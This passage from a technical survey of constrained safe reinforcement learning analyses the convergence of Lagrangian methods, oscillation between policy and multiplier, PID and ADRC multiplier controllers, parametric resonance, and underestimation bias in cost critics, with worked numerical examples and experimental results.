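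For example, the step sizes 1/k^0.6, 1/k^0.8 and 1/k meet all three conditions. Each component is ten times slower than the one before it after 100,000 updates, and a hundred times slower after ten billion. A designer can start with a larger gap by multiplying the sequences by different constants, but a constant gap, however large, does not satisfy the theorem.

### How the convergence proof works

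The proof by Yu and colleagues goes through the timescales from fastest to slowest.

The proof starts with the critics and treats the policy and the multiplier as fixed. Learning the critics is then ordinary policy evaluation, which converges if the Bellman update is a contraction. For the reward critic, this is a standard result. For the safety critic, the proof uses the discounted version of the Bellman equation, whose update is also a contraction. If two candidate safety value functions differ by at most 1 in any state, taking the maximum of each with the same h(s) cannot increase the difference, and multiplying by γ then reduces it to at most γ. Repeated updates therefore bring every starting estimate to the same solution, which is the discounted safety value of the current policy.

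The next part of the argument covers the policy, with the multiplier still fixed and the critics now accurate. Each policy update is a step along the true gradient of the Lagrangian, plus a sampling error that averages to zero and a critic error that vanishes as the critics converge. In the long run, the policy's path approaches that of a differential equation that always moves uphill on the Lagrangian, and the policy settles at a local maximum.

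The proof's analysis of the multiplier assumes that the policy has already reached the local maximum for the current multiplier. The multiplier then descends the Lagrangian to a local minimum. The result is a local saddle point, where no small change to the policy raises the Lagrangian and no small change to the multiplier lowers it. A standard theorem of constrained optimization then implies that the policy is locally optimal for the constrained problem. The algorithm reaches such a policy with probability one.

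### What the theorem does not guarantee

"Locally optimal" means no small change to the policy's weights would improve it. A very different policy might earn far more reward within the same constraints. For instance, a robot that has learned to pass an obstacle on the left may never discover the shorter route on the right, because every policy in between drives into the obstacle.

The theorem also does not cover safety during training. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their method causes more violations early on because it explores the boundary of the feasible set. These violations hardly matter for a simulated robot, but they could rule the method out for a real one. The theorem does not cover how long convergence takes, either.

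The theorem's assumptions don't match the experiments, which use neural networks, as an appendix to the paper discusses. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, while the tasks have continuous ones. It requires the networks' outputs to change smoothly with their weights and inputs, within known bounds, which is hard to establish for deep networks. It also requires the weights to stay within a bounded region, and Yu and colleagues clip the gradients instead. Finally, it requires learning rates with an infinite sum, which is impossible in a finite training run.

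The last stage of the proof also needs the multiplier's gradient to change smoothly as the multiplier moves, which can fail. In the robot example from the previous section, the best policy switches from fast to slow as the penalty passes 4, and the expected cost drops abruptly from 0.9 to 0. A slow multiplier gives the policy and the critics more time to adjust before the multiplier moves again, but it doesn't remove this jump.

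### The learning rates in the experiments

The pseudocode for RCRL updates every component after each action, but the quadrotor experiments update the policy and the multiplier less often. All learning rates fall steadily during training.

| Component | Learning rate at the start | Learning rate at the end | Updated every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both critics | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | step |
| Policy | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 steps |
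| Multiplier network | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 12 steps |

Dividing each learning rate by its update interval gives a rough measure of speed. At the start, the critics are 20 times as fast as the policy, and the policy is 100 times as fast as the multiplier network. By the end, these ratios have fallen to 4 and 30. The speeds are in the order the theorem requires, but it also requires the ratios to grow without limit, and here they shrink. The measure is rough because the same change in the weights can affect one network's output much more than another's.

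Yu and colleagues compared this version of RCRL with SAC-Lagrangian, a method with a cost critic and a single multiplier. RCRL learned to fly the quadrotor without violations. SAC-Lagrangian earned more reward but often broke the altitude limit. However, SAC-Lagrangian's multiplier had a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, 15 times the policy's rate at the start of training and 300 times the policy's rate at the end. It therefore did not follow the order of timescales that the theory recommends.

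This weakens the comparison, though it is hard to say by how much. SAC-Lagrangian's multiplier is a single number, so a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ moves it by roughly 0.0003 per update, or about 3 over 10,000 updates. RCRL's multiplier network has about 69,000 weights, and many tiny changes can add up to a large change in its output. SAC-Lagrangian also constrains a different quantity from RCRL, the expected cumulative cost. The experiment cannot show whether RCRL did better because of its safety value function, its state-wise multipliers or its slower multiplier updates. Testing timescale separation itself would require running the same method with several ratios between the learning rates.

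The second version of RCRL, which trains on fresh batches of experience, departs further from the theorem because its critics and policy have the same learning rate throughout. The multiplier network's rate is a third of theirs. In simulated navigation tasks, this version still met the constraints better than the methods Yu and colleagues compared it with. It fits its critics to the outcomes of episodes that the current policy has just completed, so outdated data affects them less. Training on fresh data is thus another way to keep a critic up to date, besides raising its learning rate.

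### Adding a fourth timescale

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to stochastic policies and environments, which RCRL's theory excludes. They also criticize RCRL because, in infeasible states, minimizing the worst violation doesn't necessarily bring the system back to safety. If every violation counts as 1, for example, the worst violation is 1 whether the system is outside the permitted region for one step or forever. In a simple simulated system with violations scored this way, their RCRL controller stayed in the infeasible region, while their own method, which minimizes the discounted sum of violations, returned to the feasible one.

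Their method trains an additional network, p(s), to estimate the probability that even the safest policy will violate the constraint from state s. The policy mainly reduces cost where p(s) is close to 1, and maximizes reward under the constraint where p(s) is close to 0. This network learns more slowly than the policy and faster than the multiplier, so the method has four timescales. The convergence proof has the same structure as RCRL's, with one more stage.

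The network p(s) has to learn more slowly than the policy because it learns from the paths the policy takes. If it learns too fast, it estimates how dangerous the current policy is instead of how dangerous the state would be under the safest policy. If it learns too slowly, the multiplier becomes very large before p(s) has identified the infeasible states, and the policy gives up reward in every state.

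Ganai and colleagues tested this by changing the learning rate of p(s) and no others. Changing it by a factor of ten in either direction cut the reward by about half and generally left the cost unchanged. Changing it by a factor of 100 reduced the reward to almost nothing and generally lowered the cost. This is more direct evidence that relative speeds matter than the RCRL experiments provide. But the result was excessive caution, not oscillation or divergence, and the experiment did not vary the speed of the critics relative to the policy.

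The original settings don't meet the theorem's conditions either. The learning rates start at 1 × 10⁻³ for the critics, 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the policy, 1 × 10⁻⁴ for p(s) and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the multiplier, and all decay linearly to zero. Each rate therefore stays about 2 to 3.3 times the next throughout training. These moderate gaps gave good results in most of the tasks, so they can work in practice even though the proof doesn't cover them.

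### Oscillation that spreads between states

A multiplier network can also cause oscillation that a slow learning rate doesn't remove. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* attributes part of the oscillation to all states sharing the same weights, so a correction in one state also changes the multipliers of similar states.

For example, suppose the multiplier network has a single weight w, which starts at zero. The multiplier is w in a dangerous state A and 0.8w in a neighbouring safe state B. The safety critic's estimate is +2 in A and −0.1 in B, and the step size is 0.1. Gradient ascent adds 0.2 to w because of A and subtracts only 0.008 because of B. The multiplier in B rises to about 0.15, although it should be zero, and the policy starts to avoid a safe state.

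The opposite error can follow once the policy stays away from A, because most new data then come from states like B, and each update on them lowers w by another 0.008. After 24 such updates, w and the penalty in A are back at zero, although A is as dangerous as before. The policy may then return to A and start the cycle again. The first error comes from generalization and the second from forgetting, and both can occur even if the critic is exact.

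The proposed method, called SAC-ALaM, changes how the multiplier network learns. It first computes the value that the multiplier should have in each state,

target(s) = max{ 0, λ(s) + ρ F(s) },

where F(s) is the estimated violation and ρ is a positive penalty factor. Then it trains the network to match these targets. In the example with ρ = 0.1, the targets are 0.2 for A and 0 for B. The best compromise for a single weight is w = 0.12, which gives B a multiplier of 0.10 instead of 0.15. A larger network could match both targets. Gradient ascent has no such target for B, so nothing tells it that the multiplier there should stay at zero.

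SAC-ALaM also adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian. The effective weight on cost becomes λ + ρF, or zero if this is negative, where λ is the multiplier, ρ is the penalty coefficient and F is the cost minus the limit. With λ = 1, ρ = 0.2 and a cost 2 above the limit, the weight rises to 1.4 before λ changes.

The paper proves that the method converges to a globally optimal policy. This is a stronger result than RCRL's, but it requires stronger assumptions. Expected reward must be a concave function of the policy and the violation must be a convex one, which rules out separate local optima. The networks must also represent their targets exactly. The paper justifies the convexity assumption as necessary for the proof, but does not show that it holds for real tasks.

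The experiments cover eight simulated tasks with five seeds each. A method with an ordinary multiplier network oscillated strongly, while SAC-ALaM had much smoother learning curves, fewer violations and higher final reward. A variant that kept the quadratic penalty but trained the multiplier network by gradient ascent oscillated more than the full method, which supports the claim that how this network is trained matters. The experiments did not measure generalization and forgetting separately. A method with a single multiplier also oscillated, so the spread between states cannot be the whole explanation.

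In these experiments, the critics and the policy had the same learning rate, 1 × 10⁻⁴. The multiplier network learned much more slowly, with a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and five updates every 200 steps. Training was still stable, so these tasks did not require the critics to have a higher learning rate than the policy.

However, the quadratic penalty relies on the critic's estimate of the violation, so it does not correct a lagging critic. In the example at the start of this section, the true cost is 27 and the estimate is 22.5, which is 2.5 below the limit. With λ = 1 and ρ = 0.2, the weight on cost immediately drops to 0.5, whereas an accurate estimate would have raised it to 1.4.

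## Oscillation between the policy and the penalty weight

A method with a single multiplier can oscillate even if both critics are exact, although it has no multiplier network that could spread errors between states. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, even while the policy is already reducing that cost.

### A cycle with exact critics

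Suppose a vehicle gains 2 units of reward and 1 unit of cost for every unit of speed, so reward and penalty balance when the penalty weight is 2. The weight starts at 1, and the vehicle is going slightly too fast to meet the cost limit. Reward still outweighs the penalty, so the policy speeds up, while the weight rises because the cost is above the limit. Once the weight passes 2, the policy starts to slow down, but the weight keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit. By then the penalty is far too strong, so the vehicle slows well below the permitted speed. The weight then falls until the cost climbs back to the limit, when the penalty is too weak to keep the vehicle from speeding up past the limit again.

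Two equations describe this cycle near a solution. Let x be the policy's deviation from the solution, positive when the cost is too high, and let m be the multiplier's deviation from its correct value. With time counted in policy updates,

dx/dt = −a x − c m

dm/dt = k c x

Here c is a single number, the change in cost per unit of x, and k sets how fast the multiplier changes. The number a measures how sharply the penalized reward decreases on either side of the solution. In the vehicle example, a is zero because reward and cost both increase linearly.

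When a = 0, the quantity kx² + m² stays constant, so the policy and the multiplier circle the solution forever. When a is positive, this quantity shrinks and they spiral in towards the solution. For a = 0.1, c = 1 and k = 0.05, a full cycle takes about 29 updates, and each swing is 24% as large as the one before.

In gradient descent-ascent, the policy climbs the Lagrangian while the multiplier descends it. Real algorithms take discrete steps, which makes the cycling worse. Suppose a = 0 and each update changes x by −0.1m and m by +0.1x, both computed from the old values. Then x² + m² grows by 1% per update, and after 100 updates the swings are 64% wider. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (Baelde, 2026) derives the stability condition for discrete steps. In the units used here, it is kc² < a, which the example with a = 0.1 and k = 0.05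 satisfies.

There is no oscillation if the multiplier changes slowly enough. In the continuous equations, this requires kc² to be at most a²/4, which is 0.0025 in the example. But with k = 0.0005, a multiplier that starts too low takes about 190 updates to close 63% of the gap to its equilibrium value, and the policy violates the constraint in the meantime.

### A multiplier that depends on a lagging critic

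Now suppose the multiplier depends on a cost critic whose estimate trails the true cost by a time T. If y is the critic's estimate of x, then T dy/dt = x − y, and the multiplier follows dm/dt = kcy. Solutions of the form e^(zt) must satisfy

T z³ + (1 + aT) z² + a z + kc² = 0.

The Routh–Hurwitz criterion, a standard test of whether all such solutions die out, gives the condition

kc² < a/T + a².

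With a = 0.1, c = 1 and k = 0.05, the largest tolerable lag is T = 2.5.

| Critic's lag T | Multiplier speed k | Size of each swing relative to the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 2.5 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.58 |

At a lag of 5, the oscillation grows by 75% per cycle, and slowing the multiplier to k = 0.02 makes it die out again. A critic that closes 10% of the gap at each update, like the one in the earlier example of a drifting cost, has a lag of about 10, so it would need a k below 0.02. If a is zero, any lag makes the oscillation grow.

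The policy also relies on a reward critic. If the reward gradient lags by the same T, the restoring force −ax is also delayed. The condition tightens to kc² < a/T, and the largest tolerable lag falls from 2.5 to 2.

This linear model illustrates how a lagging critic can turn an oscillation that would have died out into one that grows. Its numbers don't predict when a particular network will oscillate, because in real training the policy has many thousands of weights, the critic's error is more than a simple delay, and the multiplier can't fall below zero.

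### Multipliers that use measured costs

Many on-policy methods don't contain this loop, because they update the multiplier λ from the measured cost of recent episodes. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* documents a widely used type of implementation. In its example, the episode cost is 50 and the limit is 25, so the update raises λ. The policy still learns from the critics' reward and cost advantages, combined as (Aʳ − λAᶜ)/(1 + λ). Dividing by 1 + λ keeps a large multiplier from producing very large policy updates.

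In the linear model, the system is stable for every positive a if the multiplier uses the true cost, even if the reward gradient lags. But algorithms often average measured costs over a window, which can introduce a delay. In one of Baelde's agents, averaging the cost over the last 10 steps reduced the damping ratio, which measures how quickly oscillations die out, from 0.063 to 0.034.

Off-policy methods are more prone to this oscillation when they use a critic to estimate the cost. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the multiplier needs more accurate estimates than the policy does. A reward critic can be far off and still improve the policy, as long as it ranks the actions correctly. The multiplier, however, depends on whether the estimated cost is above a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and the critic overestimates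 the cost of every action by 3. The ranking of actions stays the same, but a true cost of 23 is estimated as 26, so the multiplier rises when it should fall.

In the linear model, a constant error like this moves the point where training settles, here to a true cost of 22, but does not cause oscillation. Oscillation requires an error that changes as the policy changes, such as the error a lag produces.

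### Adding a proportional term

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) applies control engineering to this oscillation. It builds on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, who showed that an optimizer with a Lagrange multiplier behaves like a damped oscillator. In control terms, the usual multiplier update is pure integral control, because it responds only to the accumulated error. This typically makes the multiplier trail the cost by a quarter of a cycle, as in the vehicle example.

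A PID controller combines three responses to an error. With e = Jᶜ(π) − d, the multiplier becomes

λ = max{ 0, Kₚ e + Kᵢ (sum of past e) + K_d (recent change in e) }.

The proportional term Kₚe adds a penalty that is largest when the violation is largest and disappears as soon as the cost returns to the limit. In the linear model, it raises the damping from a to a + Kₚc². With Kₚ = 0.2, each swing shrinks to about 0.3% of the one before, compared with 24% without the term. If the critic has a lag of 5, any Kₚ above about 0.07 also stops the swings from growing.

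The derivative term responds to a rising cost before it reaches the limit. Stooke and colleagues warn that this term may be prone to instability. The proportional term has a drawback too, because it passes every random fluctuation in the measured cost directly to the penalty.

On DoggoButton1, a simulated robot task in the Safety Gym benchmark, the plain multiplier and the cost oscillated throughout training under a cost limit of 200. PID control damped the oscillation and sharply reduced violations. In 2020 it set a new state of the art on Safety Gym.

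Later comparisons disagree about how much PID control helps. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and plain Lagrangian training, even after considerable tuning. On a car navigation task, both methods had a mean reward of 2.91, and the mean cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without it. The worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID and at least 64 without it.

Results are more favourable to PID on HASARD, a more recent benchmark with first-person camera images. In archived results tabulated by Yu, Song and colleagues, PID earned more reward than the plain multiplier in all 18 settings and also had lower cost in 16 of them. These are averages at the end of training, so they are weak evidence about oscillation during training. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) note in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that automatic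 multiplier updates are standard practice, although empirical evidence on them is limited.

### The quadratic penalty and its energy argument

An augmented Lagrangian, such as the one in SAC-ALaM, adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian. Near a solution, a penalty of (ρ/2)(Jᶜ − d)² adds ρc² to the damping, the same amount as a proportional gain of ρ.

Wu and colleagues use this penalty in an off-policy method called CAL, and explain its effect through an "energy" made up of the squared speeds of the policy and the multiplier. In the linear model, a suitable version is

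E = (dx/dt)² + (1/k)(dm/dt)².

The interaction between policy and multiplier only moves energy from one to the other, so its contributions to the change in E cancel. What remains is

dE/dt = −2(a + ρc²)(dx/dt)².

The energy can therefore only fall, as long as a + ρc² is positive. This holds even for some solutions that would otherwise be unstable. If a is −0.05, the policy drifts away from the solution when ρ = 0, but with ρ = 0.2 and c = 1 the total damping is 0.15 and the policy returns. Wu and colleagues likewise prove that, in their method, a sufficiently large penalty makes the energy fall steadily near a locally optimal policy, so the updates become smaller.

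The proof assumes continuous time, where a larger penalty is never a problem. With discrete steps, a policy update overshoots by more than the error it was correcting once a + ρc² exceeds about 2. The proof also treats the estimated cost as a fixed function of the policy, but a lagging critic's estimate also depends on earlier policies. In the linear model, the penalty tolerates this lag just as well as a proportional term does, because both give the same equation.

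A quadratic penalty and a proportional term in the multiplier affect damping differently when the cost function is curved. Stooke and colleagues show that the quadratic penalty then adds another term to the damping, which can have the wrong sign. The proportional term avoids this and does not require changing the policy's objective.

### Disturbance rejection and a gradually tightening limit

Control engineers often prefer active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) to PID because it needs less tuning. ADRC treats everything that pushes a system off course as a single disturbance, which it estimates and compensates for while the system runs. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies ADRC to the multiplier, where the disturbance includes the changing policy and the noise in the measured cost.

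Their method also replaces the fixed limit with a path that starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to the limit. For example, if the cost is initially 75 and not changing, the limit is 25 and the path's speed parameter is 0.1, the temporary limit is about 62 after 10 units of training time and 27 after 50. Starting at the current cost avoids a large initial violation, which would accumulate in the multiplier and make it overshoot.

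The update rule itself is close to PID. If the path stays at the limit and the gain ω of the disturbance estimator is constant, the rule reduces to a PID controller with

Kₚ = k₁ + ωk₂, Kᵢ = ωk₁, K_d = k₂ + ω,

where k₁ and k₂ are two gains that the designer chooses. The new elements are therefore the moving limit and a rule that sets ω from the observed costs. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with a large enough ω, the estimator is more accurate and lags less than integral control. That theorem does not compare it with PID.

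The table compares the three multiplier rules, combined with four learning algorithms, by the share of training during which the cost exceeded its limit in RacecarGoal, a simulated driving task.

| Learning algorithm | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| TD3 | 75% | 73% | 71% |

PPO and TRPO, which learn from fresh data, benefited most. DDPG and TD3, which reuse stored experience, hardly benefited in this task, although ADRC cut TD3's violation rate from 81% to 41% in another task, CarPush. The results varied widely between seeds. With PPO, for instance, the standard deviation was 25 percentage points for PID and 22 for ADRC.

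An experiment that removed parts of the method suggests that the moving limit matters a great deal. With PPO, the full method exceeded the limit 33% of the time, compared with 65% without the moving limit, 54% without the adaptive estimator gain, and 79% for PID. Much of the improvement therefore came from changing what the multiplier had to achieve early in training, and the same moving limit could be combined with a PID controller.

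ADRC's results still depend on tuning. When Zhang and colleagues varied its gain k₁ from 0.01 to 1, the violation rate rose from 20% to 70%. Every setting beat the PID baseline of 79%, but the 50-point spread across gains was larger than the 9-point improvement over PID at the worst setting.

### A penalty computed afresh for each batch

Yu, Song and colleagues propose structural dual adaptation, which replaces the accumulating multiplier. They first consider an algorithm that solves for the multiplier exactly while the policy is fixed. The best multiplier is then zero if the cost is below the limit and the largest permitted value if it is above. With a limit of 25 and a maximum multiplier of 10, a change in cost from 24.9 to 25.1 moves the multiplier from 0 to 10. This switching, called bang-bang control, occurs even if the cost estimates are exact.

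Their method makes the response gradual. For each batch of episodes it finds the multiplier that satisfies

λ = β( J + W(λ) − d ),

limited to the range from 0 to 10. J is the average cost of the batch. W(λ) is a weighted average that gives more weight to episodes with a high reward after the penalty, and β sets the strength of the response. A simple search finds the solution, so the multiplier needs no learning rate.

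If every episode has the same cost J, then W equals J and the multiplier is β(2J − d). With β = 0.1 and d = 25, the multiplier is 1.5 at a cost of 20, 2.5 at a cost of 25 and 3.5 at a cost of 30. The penalty starts at a cost of 12.5, well below the limit of 25, and falls as soon as the cost does. In this respect it resembles proportional control, which does not accumulate past errors that could cause overshoot.

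An accumulating multiplier keeps moving until the cost is at the limit. Without that memory, the cost settles wherever the formula yields the multiplier that the task requires. In this example, the cost settles at the limit of 25 only if the task needs a multiplier of 2.5. If it needs 3.5, the cost settles at 30 and the policy violates the constraint. If it needs 1.5, the cost settles at 20 and the policy may give up reward. Yu, Song and colleagues prove that the method finds the exact optimum only for a particular β, which depends on the unknown optimal multiplier.

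A small-gain theorem gives a condition under which the policy and the multiplier converge. Let q be the most the best policy can change per unit change in the multiplier, times the most the multiplier can change per unit change in the policy. The condition is that q stays below 1. If the two limits are 0.5 and 1.2, for example, q is 0.6, and an initial deviation of 1 shrinks to at most 0.6 after one trip round the loop. The theorem also allows for persistent errors in the critics, which leave the policy with a final deviation of at most their direct effect divided by 1 − q. That bound is 2.5 times the direct effect when q is 0.6 and 10 times when q is 0.9. Circulating errors therefore don't have to make training unstable, though the theorem holds only for tables of states and actions with a bonus for random behaviour.

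The experiments used neural networks and five seeds. In Ant, a walking task with a cost limit of 25, the share of updates with a violation fell from 38.7% with a plain multiplier to 6.7%. In Walker2d, it fell from 41.7% to 13.0%. The multiplier's average change per update was 10 to 12 times as large as with the plain method. Stability depends on whether the multiplier moves at the right time, so large movements are not in themselves a sign of instability.

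A comparison with a simpler variant supports this. The variant began penalizing at the same cost level and responded equally strongly to a constant cost, but did not use the batch's average cost to adjust its threshold. In Ant, its multiplier moved by almost the same average amount per update, yet the variant violated the limit in 24.8% of updates. However, the final cost stayed below the limit for every β from 0.1 to infinity, even though the average change in the multiplier rose to about nine times its original size. The small-gain guarantee cannot cover an infinite β, so its condition was not necessary for good final results.

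### Resonance when costs change periodically

The examples so far all assume that the task stays the same. Baelde studied tasks that change in a regular cycle, such as automated bidding for advertisements. A bidding program has to spend a fixed budget over a day, but the same bid buys a different number of advertisements at night than in the evening. In the linear model, the cost sensitivity c therefore rises and falls periodically.

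A periodic change in c can amplify the oscillation between policy and multiplier, much as a child makes a swing go higher by crouching and standing up in rhythm. This effect, called parametric resonance, is strongest when c changes at twice the system's natural frequency.

Baelde proves that, in the continuous linear model, resonance cannot destabilize the system if the policy and the multiplier respond to the same changing sensitivity, because their contributions cancel. In practice they often respond to different sensitivities, because the policy uses a learned cost critic and the multiplier uses the measured cost. A critic trained on months of stored data reflects the average sensitivity, while the measured cost reflects the present one.

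The mismatch the system tolerates depends on the ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's. The table applies to a model where the reward curvature and average cost sensitivity are both 1. A mismatch of 0.2 means the two sensitivities differ by up to 20% of the average.

| Multiplier's step size relative to the policy's | Mismatch at which oscillation grows |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.61 |
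| 1 | 1.95 |
| 0.1 | never, up to the largest possible mismatch |

The convergence theorems for separated timescales require the multiplier to be the slowest component, and this resonance cannot occur under that condition. But Baelde found that in three widely used libraries, the multiplier's default step size is 117 to 167 times the policy's. The effective ratio is lower because these libraries update the policy many times for each multiplier update.

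A lagging critic is one source of mismatch. If the sensitivity varies by 40% at the resonant frequency and the ratio is 100, Baelde's formula implies that a lag of more than about 25 steps makes the oscillation grow. This happens even though the multiplier uses measured costs, so using measured costs doesn't prevent every effect of a lagging critic.

Baelde tested the theory on a version of SAC with two neural network critics. In each one-step episode, the program chose a number θ between 0 and 1 and received a reward of θ − θ²/2. It had to keep the average cost within a limit. The sensitivity varied by 40% around its average. Both critics learned from the last 5,000 steps, which covered many cycles, while the multiplier used the average cost of the last 10 steps. Each run lasted 20,000 steps and counted as locked if the multiplier oscillated strongly at half the frequency of the change in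 the task, which is the signature of parametric resonance.

The main test used a step-size ratio of 100 and five frequencies.

| Version | Locked runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary multiplier | 29 of 50 |
| PID multiplier | 2 of 50 |
| Cost critic that also received the current phase of the cycle | 0 of 25 |

At a frequency close to the predicted resonance, all ten runs with the ordinary multiplier locked. When Baelde lowered the ratio to 10 at that frequency, none of ten runs locked. This is unusually direct evidence that a mismatch between a critic and a measured cost can cause oscillation, because each comparison changed one part of the same program and Baelde had fixed the predictions beforehand.

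The linear theory predicted that at least six of ten PID runs would lock at the resonant frequency, but none did. The changing cost also pushes the multiplier up and down directly, and these swings were large enough to take it to its lower limit of zero. This limit, which the linear theory does not include, interrupted the resonance.

The damage was also small. The average cost stayed within the limit in every condition. At the resonant frequency, the ordinary version's return fell from 0.248 to 0.227, while the return was 0.232 with PID and 0.238 with the better-informed critic. The standard benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning have no such daily cycle, so parametric resonance is unlikely to explain the oscillation observed on them.

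Baelde mainly recommends basing both updates on the same cost estimate. The experiment did this by giving the critic more information, while still updating the multiplier from measured costs. An easier option, which the experiment did not test, is to update the multiplier from the critic, but then the multiplier would also be affected by the critic's bias and lag. In the same linear model, the stability condition for a lagging critic would allow a lag of only about ten steps at a ratio of 100.

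The linear model also predicts that increasing the integral gain, which makes the multiplier respond faster, weakens damping relative to the speed of the oscillation. But when Stooke and colleagues increased the gain in earlier work, the oscillations in cost shrank and eventually vanished. Baelde suggests that policy improvement disturbs the cost only at certain frequencies, and that a faster multiplier moves the natural frequency out of that range, but has not tested this explanation.

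## How the policy exploits errors in the cost critic

A cost critic learns from a limited number of samples, so some of its estimates are wrong even when it has had plenty of time to adjust to the policy. Training moves the policy towards actions with low estimated costs, and some of those estimates are low only because the critic has underestimated the true cost. This selection bias arises even if the critic's errors average zero across all actions.

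### Selecting the most underestimated action

Suppose a state has ten available actions, each with a true cost of 5. The critic's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is 5 on average, but the lowest of the ten averages about 3.46. If the policy picks the action with the lowest estimate, then with a cost limit of 4 and a step size of 0.01, the multiplier falls by about 0.005 on average, although the true cost should make it rise by 0.01. With 100 actions, the lowest estimate averages about 2.5, so the underestimate grows with the number of actions.

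A real policy maximizes Qʳ − λQᶜ, so the bias depends on the multiplier λ. Suppose the reward values of the ten actions also vary, with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward critic estimates them without error. The table shows the average bias over many such states.

| Multiplier | Estimated cost of the chosen action | True cost | Next change in the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.70 | 5 | rises |
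| 1 | 3.91 | 5 | falls |
| 3 | 3.54 | 5 | falls |

The multiplier settles near 0.85, where the estimated cost averages 4 and the true cost is still 5. All ten actions break the limit, so no multiplier could make the policy safe, but with an accurate critic the multiplier would at least keep rising. With this critic, a higher multiplier only shifts the policy further toward actions whose costs are underestimated. Training settles, without oscillating or diverging, on a policy that permanently violates the constraint while the critic's average estimate meets the limit.

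### Accumulation through bootstrapping

Bootstrapping passes the bias on to earlier states. If selection lowers each target by 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.99, the total bias b satisfies b = 0.01 + 0.99b, so it grows towards 1. A budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode corresponds to a discounted limit of about 2.5, so the critic underestimates the cost by 40% of the limit. A smaller discount factor doesn't help. With γ = 0.9, the bias is only 0.1, but the discounted limit falls to 0.25, so the bias is still 40% of it.

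Overestimates of cost don't spread as easily as underestimates. Gao, Ding and colleagues point out in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2025) that the policy tends to avoid actions with a high estimated cost, so these estimates rarely enter the targets of earlier states. The policy does choose actions whose cost is underestimated. In online learning, it then experiences their true cost and the critic can correct the error, but by then the policy may have switched to another action whose cost is underestimated.

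### Why cost errors do more harm than reward errors

Reward critics have the opposite bias, because a policy that maximizes reward picks actions whose reward the critic overestimates. This bias often does less damage, because the reward critic only has to rank the actions correctly, while the multiplier depends on how the estimated cost compares with a fixed limit.

Cost errors that differ between actions also change how the actions rank, so they misdirect the policy as well as the multiplier. In the ten-action example, an algorithm that updates the multiplier from measured costs would correctly raise it, but the policy would still move towards the actions whose costs the critic underestimates most.

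### Underestimation in trained critics

Wu and colleagues measured the cost critic's error in SAC-Lagrangian, which trains on stored experience. During training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes, averaged the discounted costs and compared the result with the critic's estimate. In both of their example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the policy often exceeded the cost limit.

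Gao and colleagues found that critics consistently underestimated the cost in several environments even when trained only on fresh data, so training on old experience is not the only cause. They tested the PID Lagrangian method and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which keeps each policy update small and checks its predicted cost against the limit. They compared the critics' estimates with reference values, each calculated from 1,000 episodes.

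These measurements show the direction of the error, but they don't isolate selection bias as its cause. A critic whose outputs start near zero underestimates any positive cost until it has learned, and a critic that lags behind the policy underestimates cost while the policy becomes more dangerous. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) reports underestimation early in training on navigation tasks, followed by violations, and attributes the underestimation to another cause, the small number of steps that incur any cost. Varying the multiplier while keeping the training data fixed would be one way to test for selection bias, but none of these papers did this.

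### An upper bound from several critics

Wu and colleagues counter the bias with an ensemble, a group of cost critics that train on the same data but start from different weights. Where the data determine the cost well, the critics should agree, and where data are scarce they should differ. The policy and the multiplier both use an upper bound on the cost:

upper bound = mean of the estimates + k × their standard deviation

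If four critics estimate the cost of an action at 3, 4, 5 and 6, the mean is 4.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.12. Adding k = 0.5 standard deviations to the mean gives an upper bound of about 5.06. With a cost limit of 5, the action is therefore unsafe according to the upper bound, even though the mean is within the limit.

In the ten-action example, four critics with independent errors would raise the lowest estimate from 3.46 to about 4.6 with k = 0.5. This is still below the true cost but above the limit of 4, so the multiplier rises. Most of the improvement comes from averaging the errors. Real critics share their training data, so their errors are partly the same, and the standard deviation doesn't reveal an error that all of them make. Each critic still bootstraps from its own estimate, so the upper bound doesn't directly correct the training targets.

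Wu and colleagues' full method, CAL, combines the upper bound with an augmented Lagrangian. It uses four cost critics for locomotion and six for navigation, with k = 0.5 in all tasks but one. They compared it over six seeds with three methods that reuse experience:

- SAC with a PID multiplier
- WCSAC, which constrains the average of the worst outcomes instead of the overall average
- CVPO, which first solves for an improved distribution of actions and then fits the policy to it

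CAL learned faster than all three on every task and had fewer violations during training. It needed far fewer samples to reach about the same final reward as the best methods that learn from fresh data.

An experiment that varied k gives more direct evidence for using the upper bound. Setting k = 0, which leaves only the mean, increased violations considerably, and on two navigation tasks, PointButton2 and CarButton1, training never produced a policy within the limit. A large k, which is more cautious, lowered the reward.

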